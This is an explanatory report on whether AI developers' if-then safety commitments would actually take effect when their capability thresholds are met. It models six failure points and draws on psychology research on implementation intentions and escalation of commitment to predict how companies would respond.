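# Do AI developers' if-then safety commitments take effect when their conditions are met?

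## What an if-then safety commitment is and what counts as firing

An if-then safety commitment is an AI developer's promise that if one of its models turns out to have a specified dangerous ability (the condition), the developer will put specified protections in place and hold the model back until they are ready (the response). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first set of such promises in September 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies that had published them by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Each company has its own name for the document containing its promises, but the general term is safety framework.

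### A worked example

The fullest plain account of the idea comes from Holden Karnofsky, who worked on it with METR in 2023 and set it out the next year in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. (He has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025 and led the 2026 rewriting of its framework, so he is a participant as well as an expositor.)

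His example is chemical and biological weapons. Very few people know how to make one, and even fewer also want to. But an expert might be able to guide a novice remotely, using messages, photographs and video. A model that could replace the expert would make that guidance available to anyone with access to the model.

The condition is therefore met when the model can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, Karnofsky describes the person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and he defines a "substantial chance" as something like more than 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic.

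If a model has that ability, its developer may offer it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and may store it only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. The first requirement is hard to meet because people keep finding jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that lead a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. The second matters because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. A developer that cannot meet both requirements must not deploy the model or even keep a copy. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development earlier, once there are warning signs that a model is close to having the ability.

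A model without the ability falls outside the promise altogether. Its developer owes the tests and nothing more.

### Why developers adopted the form

The main attraction of if-then commitments is that they postpone expensive measures until there is evidence of danger. In 2023 people in the field disagreed sharply about how soon dangerous abilities would appear, if ever, and they still disagreed in 2025. That year METR's policy director, Painter (2025), explained in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* why both camps could accept the same document. People who think the dangers are remote or imaginary should have no objection, because if they are right the company never has to take the expensive measures, while people who expect the dangers soon get a response the company has planned in advance. When Anthropic (2023) announced its framework, it could assure customers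 that current uses of Claude would not change.

A second attraction of if-then commitments is that they can change how companies plan. Painter describes company leaders who regard the teams that build more capable models as essential, and the safety and security teams as nice to have. If a company promises to stop unless its safeguards are ready, unfinished safety work could delay the next model, and Painter reports that companies hire and spend accordingly.

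Both advantages have a drawback. The commitment starts to constrain the developer when it has a model more capable than any it has sold, and strong commercial reasons to sell it. In his 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky warned against expecting voluntary commitments, in the long run, to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he looked to regulation to do that.

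### The main frameworks

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the next level's safety requirements.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. OpenAI graded its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. Based on their scores with safeguards in place, it said it would deploy only models at medium or below and further develop only those at high or below.

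Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described "Critical Capability Levels" and early-warning tests meant to give notice before a model reaches one. They also described a plan of protections to apply when a model triggers those tests. The plan was to take account of the overall balance of benefits and risks, which left the company more discretion than its two rivals had kept.

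Later the same month, sixteen companies, including these three, signed a pledge at a summit in Seoul. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish its own framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

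The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), but a framework need not contain a complete if-then commitment. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's inventory, nine had capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that serve as conditions), nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati firm. Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from an advocacy group, found that even the fuller frameworks of the largest developers had "weak teeth", since they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

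### Six steps, all of which must succeed

A commitment fires when its condition arises, the developer acknowledges as much, and the developer then carries out the promised response.

Karnofsky might object to judging frameworks by this standard. In a February 2026 post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that the core goals were to make developers hurry with their safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a substantial voluntary pause was never among them. He thinks none of those three goals requires an ironclad promise. He also credits the policy with jailbreak resistance that Anthropic would not otherwise have achieved. So a framework can do some good without firing. But fear of falling short drives preparation only as long as people inside the company expect the standard to be upheld when its conditions are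 met, and outsiders who read a promise to pause had reason to ask whether anyone would pause.

For a commitment to fire, six things have to go right.

1. The wording lets a tester recognise the condition. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, complained that the early frameworks left a lot of room for interpretation here. OpenAI's condition for weapons, for instance, turned partly on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training.
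2. Somebody detects it, and in time. A model that fails a test may pass after better prompting, further training or the addition of tools. Anthropic's first policy allowed for this with a margin: it called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods) and aimed to set the alarm about sixfold short of the real danger.
3. The developer declares it. Declaring a threshold sets off expensive obligations, which gives the developer a reason to keep quiet. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, list this perverse incentive among Anthropic's own justifications for rewriting its policy.
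4. The response is ready. Anthropic warned in 2023 that its higher levels might demand research breakthroughs. About two and a half years later, Anthropic (2026) cited a study by the research institute RAND which judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".
5. The developer carries out the response despite the cost. Painter passes on the worry of a person at a start-up of about thirty people, who thought that meeting the security requirements might mean halting everyone's research and moving the whole staff onto security.
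6. Nobody has changed the rule first. All twelve frameworks in METR's inventory provide for updates, and the Seoul signatories reserved the right to let their approaches evolve so long as they explained the changes publicly. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader argued that a promise its maker can alter at any time is no commitment at all. The change can come at any point, including before anyone has run a test.

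The chance that a commitment fires is the product of six conditional probabilities. Let $E$ be the event that a model really does reach the condition, and $S_1$ to $S_6$ the success of each step. Then

$$P(\text{fire} \mid E) = p_1 \cdot p_2 \cdot p_3 \cdot p_4 \cdot p_5 \cdot p_6$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that step $k$ succeeds, given $E$ and given that all the steps before it have succeeded.

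If each of the six steps has a 0.9 chance, the commitment's overall chance of taking effect is $0.9^6$, or about 0.53. If one step's chance drops to 0.5 and the others stay at 0.9, the overall chance falls to about 0.30. For an overall chance of 0.9, each step would need a chance of about 0.98. These figures are illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones.

The six steps are not independent, because a single cause, such as commercial pressure, can affect all of them. Commercial pressure can encourage vague wording, rush the tests, make a declaration unwelcome, leave the safeguards understaffed, make a delay more expensive and give the developer a motive to revise the rule. Suppose that pressure is light half the time, when each step succeeds with probability 0.98, and heavy the other half, when each succeeds with probability 0.82. The average for any one step is still 0.9, but the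 commitment fires about 89 percent of the time under light pressure and about 30 percent under heavy pressure. The average of the two, 59 percent, describes neither situation, and the lower figure is the relevant one for a developer whose rivals are not waiting. For the same reason, a good record from years of light pressure is weak evidence of how the commitment would work in a race.

### Five outcomes

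When a condition arises, or seems to, the result falls under one of five headings, though a messy case can belong to two.

| Outcome | What happened | Steps concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Fired as written | The developer declared the condition and carried out the whole response on time | All six succeeded |
| Fired in part | The developer declared the condition but carried out only some of the response, or did so late | 4 and 5 |
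| Condition disputed | Informed people disagree about whether the model reached the condition | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Response missing | The condition arose, the promised safeguards were absent, and the developer went ahead anyway | 4 and 5 |
| Rule rewritten | The developer removed or loosened the condition or the response before it could bind | 6 |

"As written" refers to the wording the developer published before the condition looked likely to be met. Otherwise a developer could turn any failure into a success by editing the document a week beforehand. A rewritten rule is not always worse. Karnofsky argues that a rigid promise made with poor foresight can force a company into measures that do little for safety. Listing a case under this heading means only that the original promise did not take effect.

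In some cases, the developer makes a precautionary declaration, treating the condition as met because its tests can no longer rule it out. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its model posed little risk of helping people build weapons. More than nine months later, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A precautionary declaration counts as firing in this report because the developer takes on the burden of the response, even though it leaves open whether the danger was real.

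A case in which the condition never arose belongs under none of the five headings, and it is no evidence either way about whether the developer would have responded as promised. Two developers could have identical frameworks even if one means to keep its word and the other will abandon it as soon as keeping it costs money. Until a model meets the condition, both will run their tests, report that the model falls short and release it, so observers could not tell them apart. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 in 2024 and found it below the thresholds for biological weapons, this showed that the company ran tests and published results, which bears on detection, but not what it would have done with a model that crossed those thresholds.

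Outsiders can't distinguish a condition that was met without anyone detecting it from one that was never met. A count of known cases omits these failures, so it probably makes commitments look somewhat more dependable than they are.

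## How if-then plans work in individual people, and when they fail

AI developers have faced the conditions in their commitments only a few times, too few to give a success rate. Psychologists have far more data on plans of the same form. Since the early 1990s, they have run hundreds of tests in which people decide in advance how they will respond if a certain situation arises. Many of these plans concern private matters such as exercise, homework and medical appointments, so the findings apply only partly to companies. But they do suggest which steps between condition and response an if-then plan can help with.

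### Goal intentions and implementation intentions

People who sincerely intend to do something often fail to do it. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) of experiments aimed at strengthening people's intentions. A medium-to-large change in intention produced an effect on behaviour of only d = 0.36. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores; by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The gap comes mainly from people who intend to act and then don't.

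In 1993 Peter Gollwitzer, a psychologist at the University of Konstanz and New York University, proposed that such people may need a different kind of intention. A goal intention is a commitment to an outcome or behaviour, such as eating healthy food. An implementation intention is a plan to take a particular action in a particular situation. Gollwitzer and Oettingen, in *Planning Promotes Goal Striving*, give the example of a diner who decides to ask for a low-fat meal when the waiter takes her order. The situation can be an opportunity, as here, or an obstacle, such as a craving.

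An implementation intention exists only to serve a goal intention. In a safety framework, the aim of keeping models from contributing to a catastrophe corresponds to the goal intention, and the if-then commitment to the implementation intention.

### The proposed mechanism

In Gollwitzer's theory, each half of the plan has a separate effect. Naming the situation in advance keeps it active in memory, so the person notices it more readily. Linking a response to that situation lets the person begin without deliberating again.

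In *Goal Implementation*, Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer describe an experiment by Aarts and colleagues on how if-then plans affect noticing. The researchers gave students the goal of redeeming a coupon on a routine walk through a cafeteria to the exit, and told them what they would see when it was time to redeem it. Half the students turned this information into an if-then plan. In a word-recognition test before the walk, these students were quicker than the others to recognize words related to the place where they had to act. They also redeemed the coupon more often, and a statistical analysis linked this to their quicker recognition.

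To test the planned response, Brandstätter and colleagues asked people to press a button whenever a number appeared on a screen while working on another task. Some participants also planned to press especially fast at the number 3. Their responses to the 3 sped up about as much when the other task was hard as when it was easy, which suggests the planned response took little mental effort. In later experiments by Bayer and colleagues, people who had made if-then plans responded faster even when the cue flashed too briefly to see consciously.

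Plans do not seem to make people want the outcome more. Gollwitzer and Oettingen report a meta-analysis of 66 studies in which forming a plan had negligible effects on people's commitment to the goal and their confidence that they could reach it. They also describe a small study in which researchers asked hospital patients withdrawing from opiates to write a short CV before the end of the day. Eighty percent of the patients who planned when and where they would start finished the CV, compared with none of those who planned when and where they would eat lunch. The two groups reported the same commitment to writing it.

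### How large the effect is

In an early study, Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997) asked students to write a report during the Christmas holidays on how they had spent Christmas Eve. Students who had also planned when, where and how to start were about three times as likely to write it. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) pooled 94 tests of such plans in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* and found an average effect of d = 0.65.

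Gollwitzer and Sheeran studied the question again with Listrom in 2024, this time using 642 tests. The Behavioral Scientist's reference article *Implementation Intentions* gives the new average effect as d = 0.36 overall and d = 0.27 for changes in behaviour. The overall figure is higher because it also includes effects on thoughts, feelings and social judgments.

Even these figures may be too high. Researchers are more likely to publish a striking result than a null one, so an average of published studies tends to overstate the effect. Gollwitzer and Sheeran found little sign of this problem in 2006, since published and unpublished studies gave nearly the same average. The 2024 team applied two formal corrections. Trim-and-fill, which uses lopsidedness in the existing results to estimate the results of missing studies, barely changed the average (0.35). Robust Bayesian meta-analysis reduced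 it to 0.15, with a 95 percent interval from 0.08 to 0.22.

The stricter correction is disputed. Maier, Bartoš and Wagenmakers (2023), who developed it, combine twelve statistical models to avoid relying on a single assumption about publication bias, and they report that it outperforms older methods in simulations. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the method pulls real effects too far towards zero. Both sides could accept that plans have some effect. The corrected figure of 0.15 covers all outcomes together, so it does not provide a corrected figure for behaviour alone. But the 0.27 for behaviour is uncorrected, and it is probably safer to treat it as somewhat too high.

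Suppose that 50 out of 100 people would carry out an intention without a plan. If the tendency to follow through is normally distributed, a plan with effect size $d$ raises the share who act to $\Phi(d)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For behaviour, $d$ is 0.27 and $\Phi(0.27)$ is about 0.61, so about 61 of the 100 would act if they had a plan.

| Estimate | d | People out of 100 who act, if 50 would have acted without a plan |
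|---|---|---|
| 2006, all goals | 0.65 | 74 |
| 2024, all outcomes | 0.36 | 64 |
| 2024, behaviour only | 0.27 | 61 |
| 2024, all outcomes, stricter correction | 0.15 | 56 |

On the behaviour estimate, if-then planning raises the number of people who act from 50 in 100 to about 61. That is a good improvement for a few minutes of planning, but about 39 in 100 still don't act.

### Two field trials

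Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011), in *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates*, tested plans on a company's employees. All of them received a mailing about flu vaccination. One version also prompted employees to write down the date they planned to get the shot, and another prompted them for both a date and a time. Of the employees who got no prompt, 33.1 percent got vaccinated. The date prompt raised the rate by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The prompt for a date and time raised it by 4.2 points, which was statistically significant. Adding a time seems to have mattered, but more than six in ten employees in that group still didn't get vaccinated.

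Carrera and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, ran a similar experiment with 877 members of a private gym in the American Midwest. They randomly assigned half to choose the days and hours of their workouts over the next two weeks, and offered them calendar invitations for those times. The other half filled in the same kind of form about their visits over the previous two weeks. The researchers counted visits from the gym's electronic check-in records, so they didn't have to rely on members' own reports.

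The planners came 2.3 times on average and the control group 2.6 times. The result was precise enough to rule out planning having increased visits by more than about 2 percent. Planners were more than twice as likely to come on a day they had chosen as on one they hadn't, so they had not filled in the form carelessly.

Carrera and colleagues suggest several reasons for the contrast with vaccination. People who already exercise have routines, and their plans may only describe those routines. A planned visit may replace an unplanned one. A gym is also open every day, so any particular hour is a weak prompt. The flu trial fits this last explanation, because its prompts worked at sites that offered vaccination on a single day but not at sites that offered it on several days.

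An AI developer's commitment partly resembles both situations. The decision to release a particular model comes at a definite moment, like a one-day clinic. Testing for dangerous abilities is more like going to the gym, because the developer must repeat it for each model and could usually do it later.

### What strengthens a plan

The 2024 meta-analysis found larger effects when plans had a true if-then format, when people were highly motivated to reach the goal, and when they rehearsed the plan. *Implementation Intentions*, Chou's guide for product designers, gives some of its figures: d = 0.43 for if-then plans against 0.29 for other formats, and 0.45 for rehearsed plans against 0.33 for unrehearsed ones. These comparisons are between separate studies, so other differences between the studies may account for part of the gap.

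The kind of motivation matters as well as its strength. Sheeran and Webb report that people are more likely to act on intentions based on their own beliefs about the results than on intentions based on social pressure. People are also more likely to act when they feel morally obliged to or expect to regret not acting. But when others notice an intention that serves a person's self-image, that person may feel they already are who they hoped to become, and do less to carry it out. Applying this to a company that wins praise for publishing a safety framework is a guess, but the possibility is a reason not to count the praise as evidence of follow-through.

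### What defeats a plan

**The cue is vague, or the person misses it.** The Behavioral Scientist contrasts a plan to study after dinner with "If I have time, then I will study", which postpones the hard decision. But a precise cue can make people more likely to miss others. In an experiment that Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer describe, people listened to a story and had to respond to every five-letter word. Those who made if-then plans about "Laura" and "mouse" caught those two words more often than people without plans, but missed more of the other five-letter words. Bieleke and colleagues (2018), in *More than planned*, also found that plans could make people perform worse when a situation called for the planned response but looked unlike the planned cue. If the same pattern holds for organisations, a developer that prepares for one form of dangerous ability could be slower to recognise another.

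An if-then plan can also fail because its owner avoids the information that would trigger it. Sheeran and Webb describe an "Ostrich Problem": few people regularly check their bank balance or household energy use, apparently because they want to keep a favourable view of how they are doing.

**The person cannot perform the response.** Someone who plans to book a medical appointment can't do so if none are available. Some responses also depend on earlier preparation, which people may not do even when their intention is strong. Similarly, a developer may reach a capability threshold before its safeguards exist.

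**Habits can override if-then plans.** Familiar surroundings can trigger a habit without a new decision, and Sheeran and Webb report that intentions predict habitual behaviour less well than other behaviour. A plan to act differently therefore has to compete with a response that is also quick and automatic, and that the person has practised many more times.

**The plan is a bad one.** Jaudas and colleagues asked people to find the shortest route through a series of mazes and told them that a green arrow marked a shortcut. It did so only 30 percent of the time. Some participants planned to press a button quickly whenever the arrow appeared. They were slower to stop relying on it than people who had only the goal, but this difference disappeared once the experimenter told them explicitly that they were failing. This gives some support to Karnofsky's worry about rigid promises made with poor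 foresight, and it suggests that clear outside feedback could help.

**The goal is weak, or another goal competes with it.** Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer report that plans helped people with a strong goal intention and did nothing for people with a weak one. When researchers told participants that they no longer had to reach the goal, their earlier plans stopped having an effect. Competing goals can also weaken an intention. In one study that Sheeran and Webb cite, subtly prompting people with the goal of moving fast undermined their intention to drive safely. People also have second thoughts when it is time to act, partly because they made the plan while calm and did not foresee how strong the temptation would be.

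### When the planned response becomes expensive

*Nothing Will Stop Me?* (Legrand, Bieleke and Gollwitzer, 2017) reports the experiments closest to a developer's predicament, in which people were given a reason not to do what they had planned. Across three experiments, 240 students played a computer card game with the goal of picking a card of the right colour as quickly as possible. Some only adopted this goal, while others also made an if-then plan to press the key as soon as they saw a matching card. One matching card always appeared before the others, so picking it was the fastest option, but it also had an unpleasant consequence that the students discovered as they played.

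Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer (2021), in *If-then planning*, set out how often the students chose the early card in the first and last quarters of each experiment:

| Consequence of choosing the early card | Instruction | First quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant noise | Goal only | 73.6% | 60.2% |
| Unpleasant noise | If-then plan | 72.4% | 70.0% |
| Pressing a key repeatedly | Goal only | 73.4% | 63.4% |
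| Pressing a key repeatedly | If-then plan | 73.8% | 76.6% |
| Losing money | Goal only | 59.9% | 39.0% |
| Losing money | If-then plan | 72.1% | 30.5% |

Students who had made if-then plans carried on when doing so was a nuisance, while those who had only the goal gradually gave up. Both groups backed off when carrying on cost them money, but the planners' rate fell by about 42 points, compared with 21 for the others. The planners also became less committed to the goal itself.

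Legrand and colleagues regard this as good news. A plan that held people to an action however much they stood to lose would be dangerous, and they conclude that planners can still stop when the loss is too great. That flexibility is a problem for anyone relying on another party's promise, because a safety commitment matters most when keeping it means a large loss. The students were playing a trivial game, though, and had promised nothing, so the result is weak evidence about how a company would behave with billions of dollars at stake. It does count against assuming that the if-then form makes a response more likely when responding means a large loss.

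### From willing individuals to companies

Most of the people in this research wanted the outcome and needed help getting to it. In a trial on breast self-examination that Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer describe, 64 percent of the women who made a plan examined themselves, against 14 percent of the control group. Of the women in the control group who did not, 70 percent said they had forgotten. So out of every 100 women without a plan, about 60 forgot and about 26 failed to act for some other reason. Planning raised the number who acted by 50 per 100, so the whole gain could have come from women who would otherwise have forgotten. These are the women's own explanations, and forgetting is an easy excuse, but the figures are consistent with plans helping people notice when to act and get started, without changing their motivation.

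A developer is unlikely to forget a threshold that it has published and that journalists and rival companies have read. It can still miss a test, run it too late or fail to recognise a dangerous ability in an unfamiliar form. The research modestly supports using precise conditions and rehearsed responses to guard against these failures, which occur in the early steps of a commitment. Even for those steps, the analogy is loose. In the experiments, the same person made the plan, noticed the cue and carried out the response. In a company, one team may write the condition, another may test the model and an executive may decide on the release. Separate experiments have examined whether if-then plans work when a group makes them.

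The greater difficulty comes when a developer's leaders notice that the condition has been met but no longer want to respond as planned. They may now think that the threshold was too cautious, or that a delay would let a rival take the market. In psychological terms, the goal intention has weakened or a competing goal has overtaken it, and a person's implementation intention then stops having much effect. A public promise has an advantage over a private plan because customers, employees and governments can penalize the developer for breaking it. But that pressure depends on people watching, and the leaders would weigh it against the disadvantages of delay.

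## How groups use stopping rules, and why they carry on with failing projects

By the time a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer has spent a lot of money on it, and the people who must decide whether to hold it back may be the ones who decided to build it. Since the 1970s, psychologists and management researchers have studied similar situations, in which someone who started a project gets bad news about it and has to decide whether to continue. People often continue, and some invest more because of what they have already invested. Researchers call this escalation of commitment.

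### Staw's experiment

Barry Staw ran the best-known demonstration, which he circulated as a working paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1974), and published in 1976. He asked 240 business students to play an executive at a company with falling profits. Half chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development. The other half were told that a predecessor had chosen. All of them then read how the chosen division had done over the next five years, and split another $20 million between the two divisions.

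Students who had picked the division themselves gave it about $13 million on average after it had done badly. Students who had inherited the same failure gave it about $9 million, close to what students gave a division that had done well. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, in which people spend more in the hope of proving their first choice right, because cutting the money would mean admitting it was a mistake.

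The result has not held up consistently. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) reports a replication in which 365 participants showed no escalation and invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which used methods fixed in advance, found partial support.

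Staw's students were also spending imaginary money. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) used real money. In its first experiment, 51 people played 100 rounds of a poker-like game for a bonus of up to €7.80. The computer placed the early bets in half the rounds. Players were more likely to keep betting when they had placed the early bets themselves. Escalation therefore seems to be real, but less reliable than its reputation suggests.

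### Pride or optimism

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled 35 years of research on what drives escalation. According to *The goal is attainable* (Liang, 2021), it concluded that self-justification was a powerful driver and found no difference between students and working professionals. Other researchers have suggested that people carry on because cancelling a project would turn a possible loss into a definite one, or because the project is nearly finished.

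People may instead carry on because they still believe in the project. Those who choose a project usually like it more than those who inherit it, so an experiment that varies only who made the choice can't show whether people continue out of pride or optimism. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that responsibility had no effect beyond this liking. Participants who had not made the choice but favoured it reinvested about as much as those who had made it. Sleesman and colleagues found that liking had only a small effect across the literature, which they thought was too small to explain the whole effect of responsibility.

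Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, tried to measure both. They gave 142 MBA students and mid-level managers a case about a company launching an improved valve for trucks. Some made the launch decision and became responsible for the product, with a place on the fast track to senior management if it succeeded. Others only gave their boss an anonymous opinion and then moved to a different project. Two years later in the case, the valve was selling poorly because of a production fault that nobody could fix, and the figures showed the company would do better to withdraw it and sell the equipment. Of the 130 people in the final analysis, 68 kept the valve on the market.

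Those who had made the launch decision were more likely to keep the product. Once the researchers controlled for how promising each person now thought the product was, this difference was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the main cause was early optimism, which influenced how people read the later figures whether or not they had made the decision. However, the estimated effect of having made the decision fell only from 0.85 to 0.80 on the statistical model's scale, and it lost significance mainly because the estimate became less precise. So although the experiment is good evidence that optimism matters, it only weakly supports the claim that responsibility for the decision doesn't.

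If pride keeps a failing project going, a company can give the decision about whether to stop to any colleague who did not make the original choice. If the cause is optimism, that colleague must also never have been convinced that the project was a good idea, and such a person may be hard to find inside a company founded to build AI models.

More information may not help much under either explanation. In three experiments, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found no bias in what information people looked for after bad news. The bias seems to lie in how people evaluate the information.

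### If-then plans in groups

*Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups* (Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer, 2015) tested whether if-then plans, which the previous section described for individuals, also help groups. Students in groups of three played a city council committee funding a new kindergarten, and decided three times how much of a budget to spend on it. The news about the project was good before the first decision, mixed before the second and mostly bad before the third, when the problems included oil in the sandbox.

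In the first experiment, all 39 groups adopted the goal of making the best possible investment decisions. Some added a second goal, to judge the project as neutral observers with no responsibility for earlier decisions. The others turned the same idea into an if-then plan to use whenever they were about to decide. Only the groups with the plan cut their spending when the news about the project got worse.

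The second experiment had 46 groups and a clearer budget. The researchers told the groups that half the available money would keep the project on schedule, and that spending less would only slow it down. Groups given no instructions and groups given only the goal of deciding well spent more as the news worsened, while groups with an if-then plan kept their spending steady. At the last decision, the groups with a plan spent significantly less than those with no instructions, but the difference between them and the goal-only groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.081).

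These results are encouraging for anyone who wants a committee to respond to bad news. But the plans limited spending without stopping the project, and no group in either experiment spent less than half the available budget. Wieber and colleagues consider this reasonable, because nothing in the story showed that the kindergarten was bound to fail. A group that has promised to halt development would have to do something much harder than limit its spending.

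### Planning to think again

Some safety frameworks promise a review without saying what action will follow. An experiment by Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) suggests how this differs from promising a specific action. People taking a knowledge test planned how they would respond to disappointing feedback. Those who had planned to switch strategy did so after a poor overall result, even if their recent answers had been improving. Those who had planned to think about how the strategy was going switched only if their recent answers were also getting worse. Planning to think made people use more of the evidence, but it also led them to keep their strategy when recent results were encouraging.

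In *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2017) tested a more general plan: "If the situation looks unfavorable, then I will deliberate thoroughly!" In their first experiment, 83 people did a version of Staw's investment task. People who had made the plan and then got bad news put less money into their original choice, on average, than people in the other three groups taken together (d = 0.59). But the plan also seemed to lower investment after good news, and its effects after good and bad news did not differ significantly. The plan may have made people more cautious in general without making them more responsive to the evidence.

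The next two experiments used the poker-like game, which lets researchers calculate the chance of losing at every step. Among 63 students, those who planned to deliberate matched their bets to the odds more closely than those who planned to decide quickly and spontaneously. They also took longer to decide when they were likely to lose. The third experiment, with 102 university and high-school students, added a group with no plan. The deliberators again followed the odds more closely than the spontaneous group, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048), and the group with no plan fell in between. The evidence that planning to deliberate is better than planning to be hasty is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is better than having no plan.

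### Stopping rules and new decision-makers

The experiment most relevant to safety frameworks tested rules that tell managers when to give up on a product. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) gave senior executives a case in which a new product was failing. According to Biyalogorsky and colleagues, between 45 and 100 percent of the executives kept the product going, depending on the experimental condition. All 20 academic experts who were shown the same financial information chose to stop.

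Boulding and colleagues tested five remedies for persisting with failing projects. Better information helped little, as did asking executives to write their own stopping rule at launch, which some then ignored. Bringing in a new decision-maker when it was time to decide worked best, followed closely by having executives commit at launch to a rule that was already fixed. Even so, under all five remedies, a larger share of executives continued than in the control group, where 14 of 41 did.

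A safety framework is more like the rule that executives wrote for themselves, because the developer chooses its own thresholds and responses. But a framework is public, which makes it harder to ignore quietly. The executives in the experiment also had no money or reputation at risk, because the product was invented.

Liang found that a stopping rule can make matters worse. He adapted the valve case for two experiments with MBA students, 128 in the first and 129 in the second. Some students had launched the valve, while others took over after someone else had managed it for two years. Some also learned that the valve had to reach a minimum market share. The valve's actual share was always slightly below that minimum.

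| Market share and minimum | Decision-maker | Continued with a stopping rule | Continued without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.75%, minimum 25% | Launched the product | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| 23.75%, minimum 25% | New to the product | 68.8% | 35.5% |
| 9.5%, minimum 10% | Launched the product | 65% | 60% |
| 9.5%, minimum 10% | New to the product | 56% | 25% |

Most students who had a rule broke it. New decision-makers were about twice as likely to continue the project when they had a rule as when they had none. Liang attributes this to the rule giving them an easier target than the product's original goals. A share of 23.75 percent that looks poor against the original forecast looks almost good enough against a minimum of 25 percent.

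The same thing could happen when a model scores slightly above a capability threshold. Its developer might focus on explaining or reducing the small excess, and pay less attention to the danger the threshold represents. No one has tested this in AI companies, but the possibility is a reason to decide in advance how to treat a result close to the threshold.

Replacing the decision-maker has limits too. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky found in *Vicarious entrapment* (2009) that a newcomer who feels connected to the original decision-maker can also escalate. Newcomers may instead quit too early. In the real-money card game, people who had not placed the early bets were more likely to abandon rounds that were worth continuing. A developer could reasonably worry that an outsider would halt the release of a safe model.

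Another proposed remedy is to hold people accountable for how they reach a decision, whatever the outcome. Simonson and Staw reported in 1992 that this reduced escalation. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, copied the original procedure as closely as they could and did not get the same result. They then tried a stronger version. FORRT's register of replications lists the whole attempt as failed in its entry *Deescalation strategies*.

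### Bad loans and new bank managers

Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from banks, where a manager who approved a loan now in trouble can admit the loss or keep hoping the borrower will recover. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. When senior managers left, the banks tended to set aside more money for loan losses and write off more bad loans. This fits the idea that the people who had approved the loans were slow to give up on them.

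The link between management changes and loan write-offs also has other possible explanations. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* points out that changes of chief executive are not random and tend to accompany changes in the fortunes of the firm and its industry. Staw and colleagues checked whether the losses had caused the departures and rejected that explanation. But a new manager also has a selfish reason to write off loans early, since the predecessor takes the blame and later results look better by comparison.

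Two other studies support a smaller effect. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found that changing the decision-maker in commercial lending reduced escalation without eliminating it. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) studied a working organisation and found conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones.

### What this predicts for AI developers

If these findings carry over to AI developers, a safety commitment will be weaker when the people who built the model decide whether it has reached the threshold than when someone who neither built it nor expected it to be safe decides. The difference should be largest when the decision requires judgement, such as interpreting an ambiguous test result.

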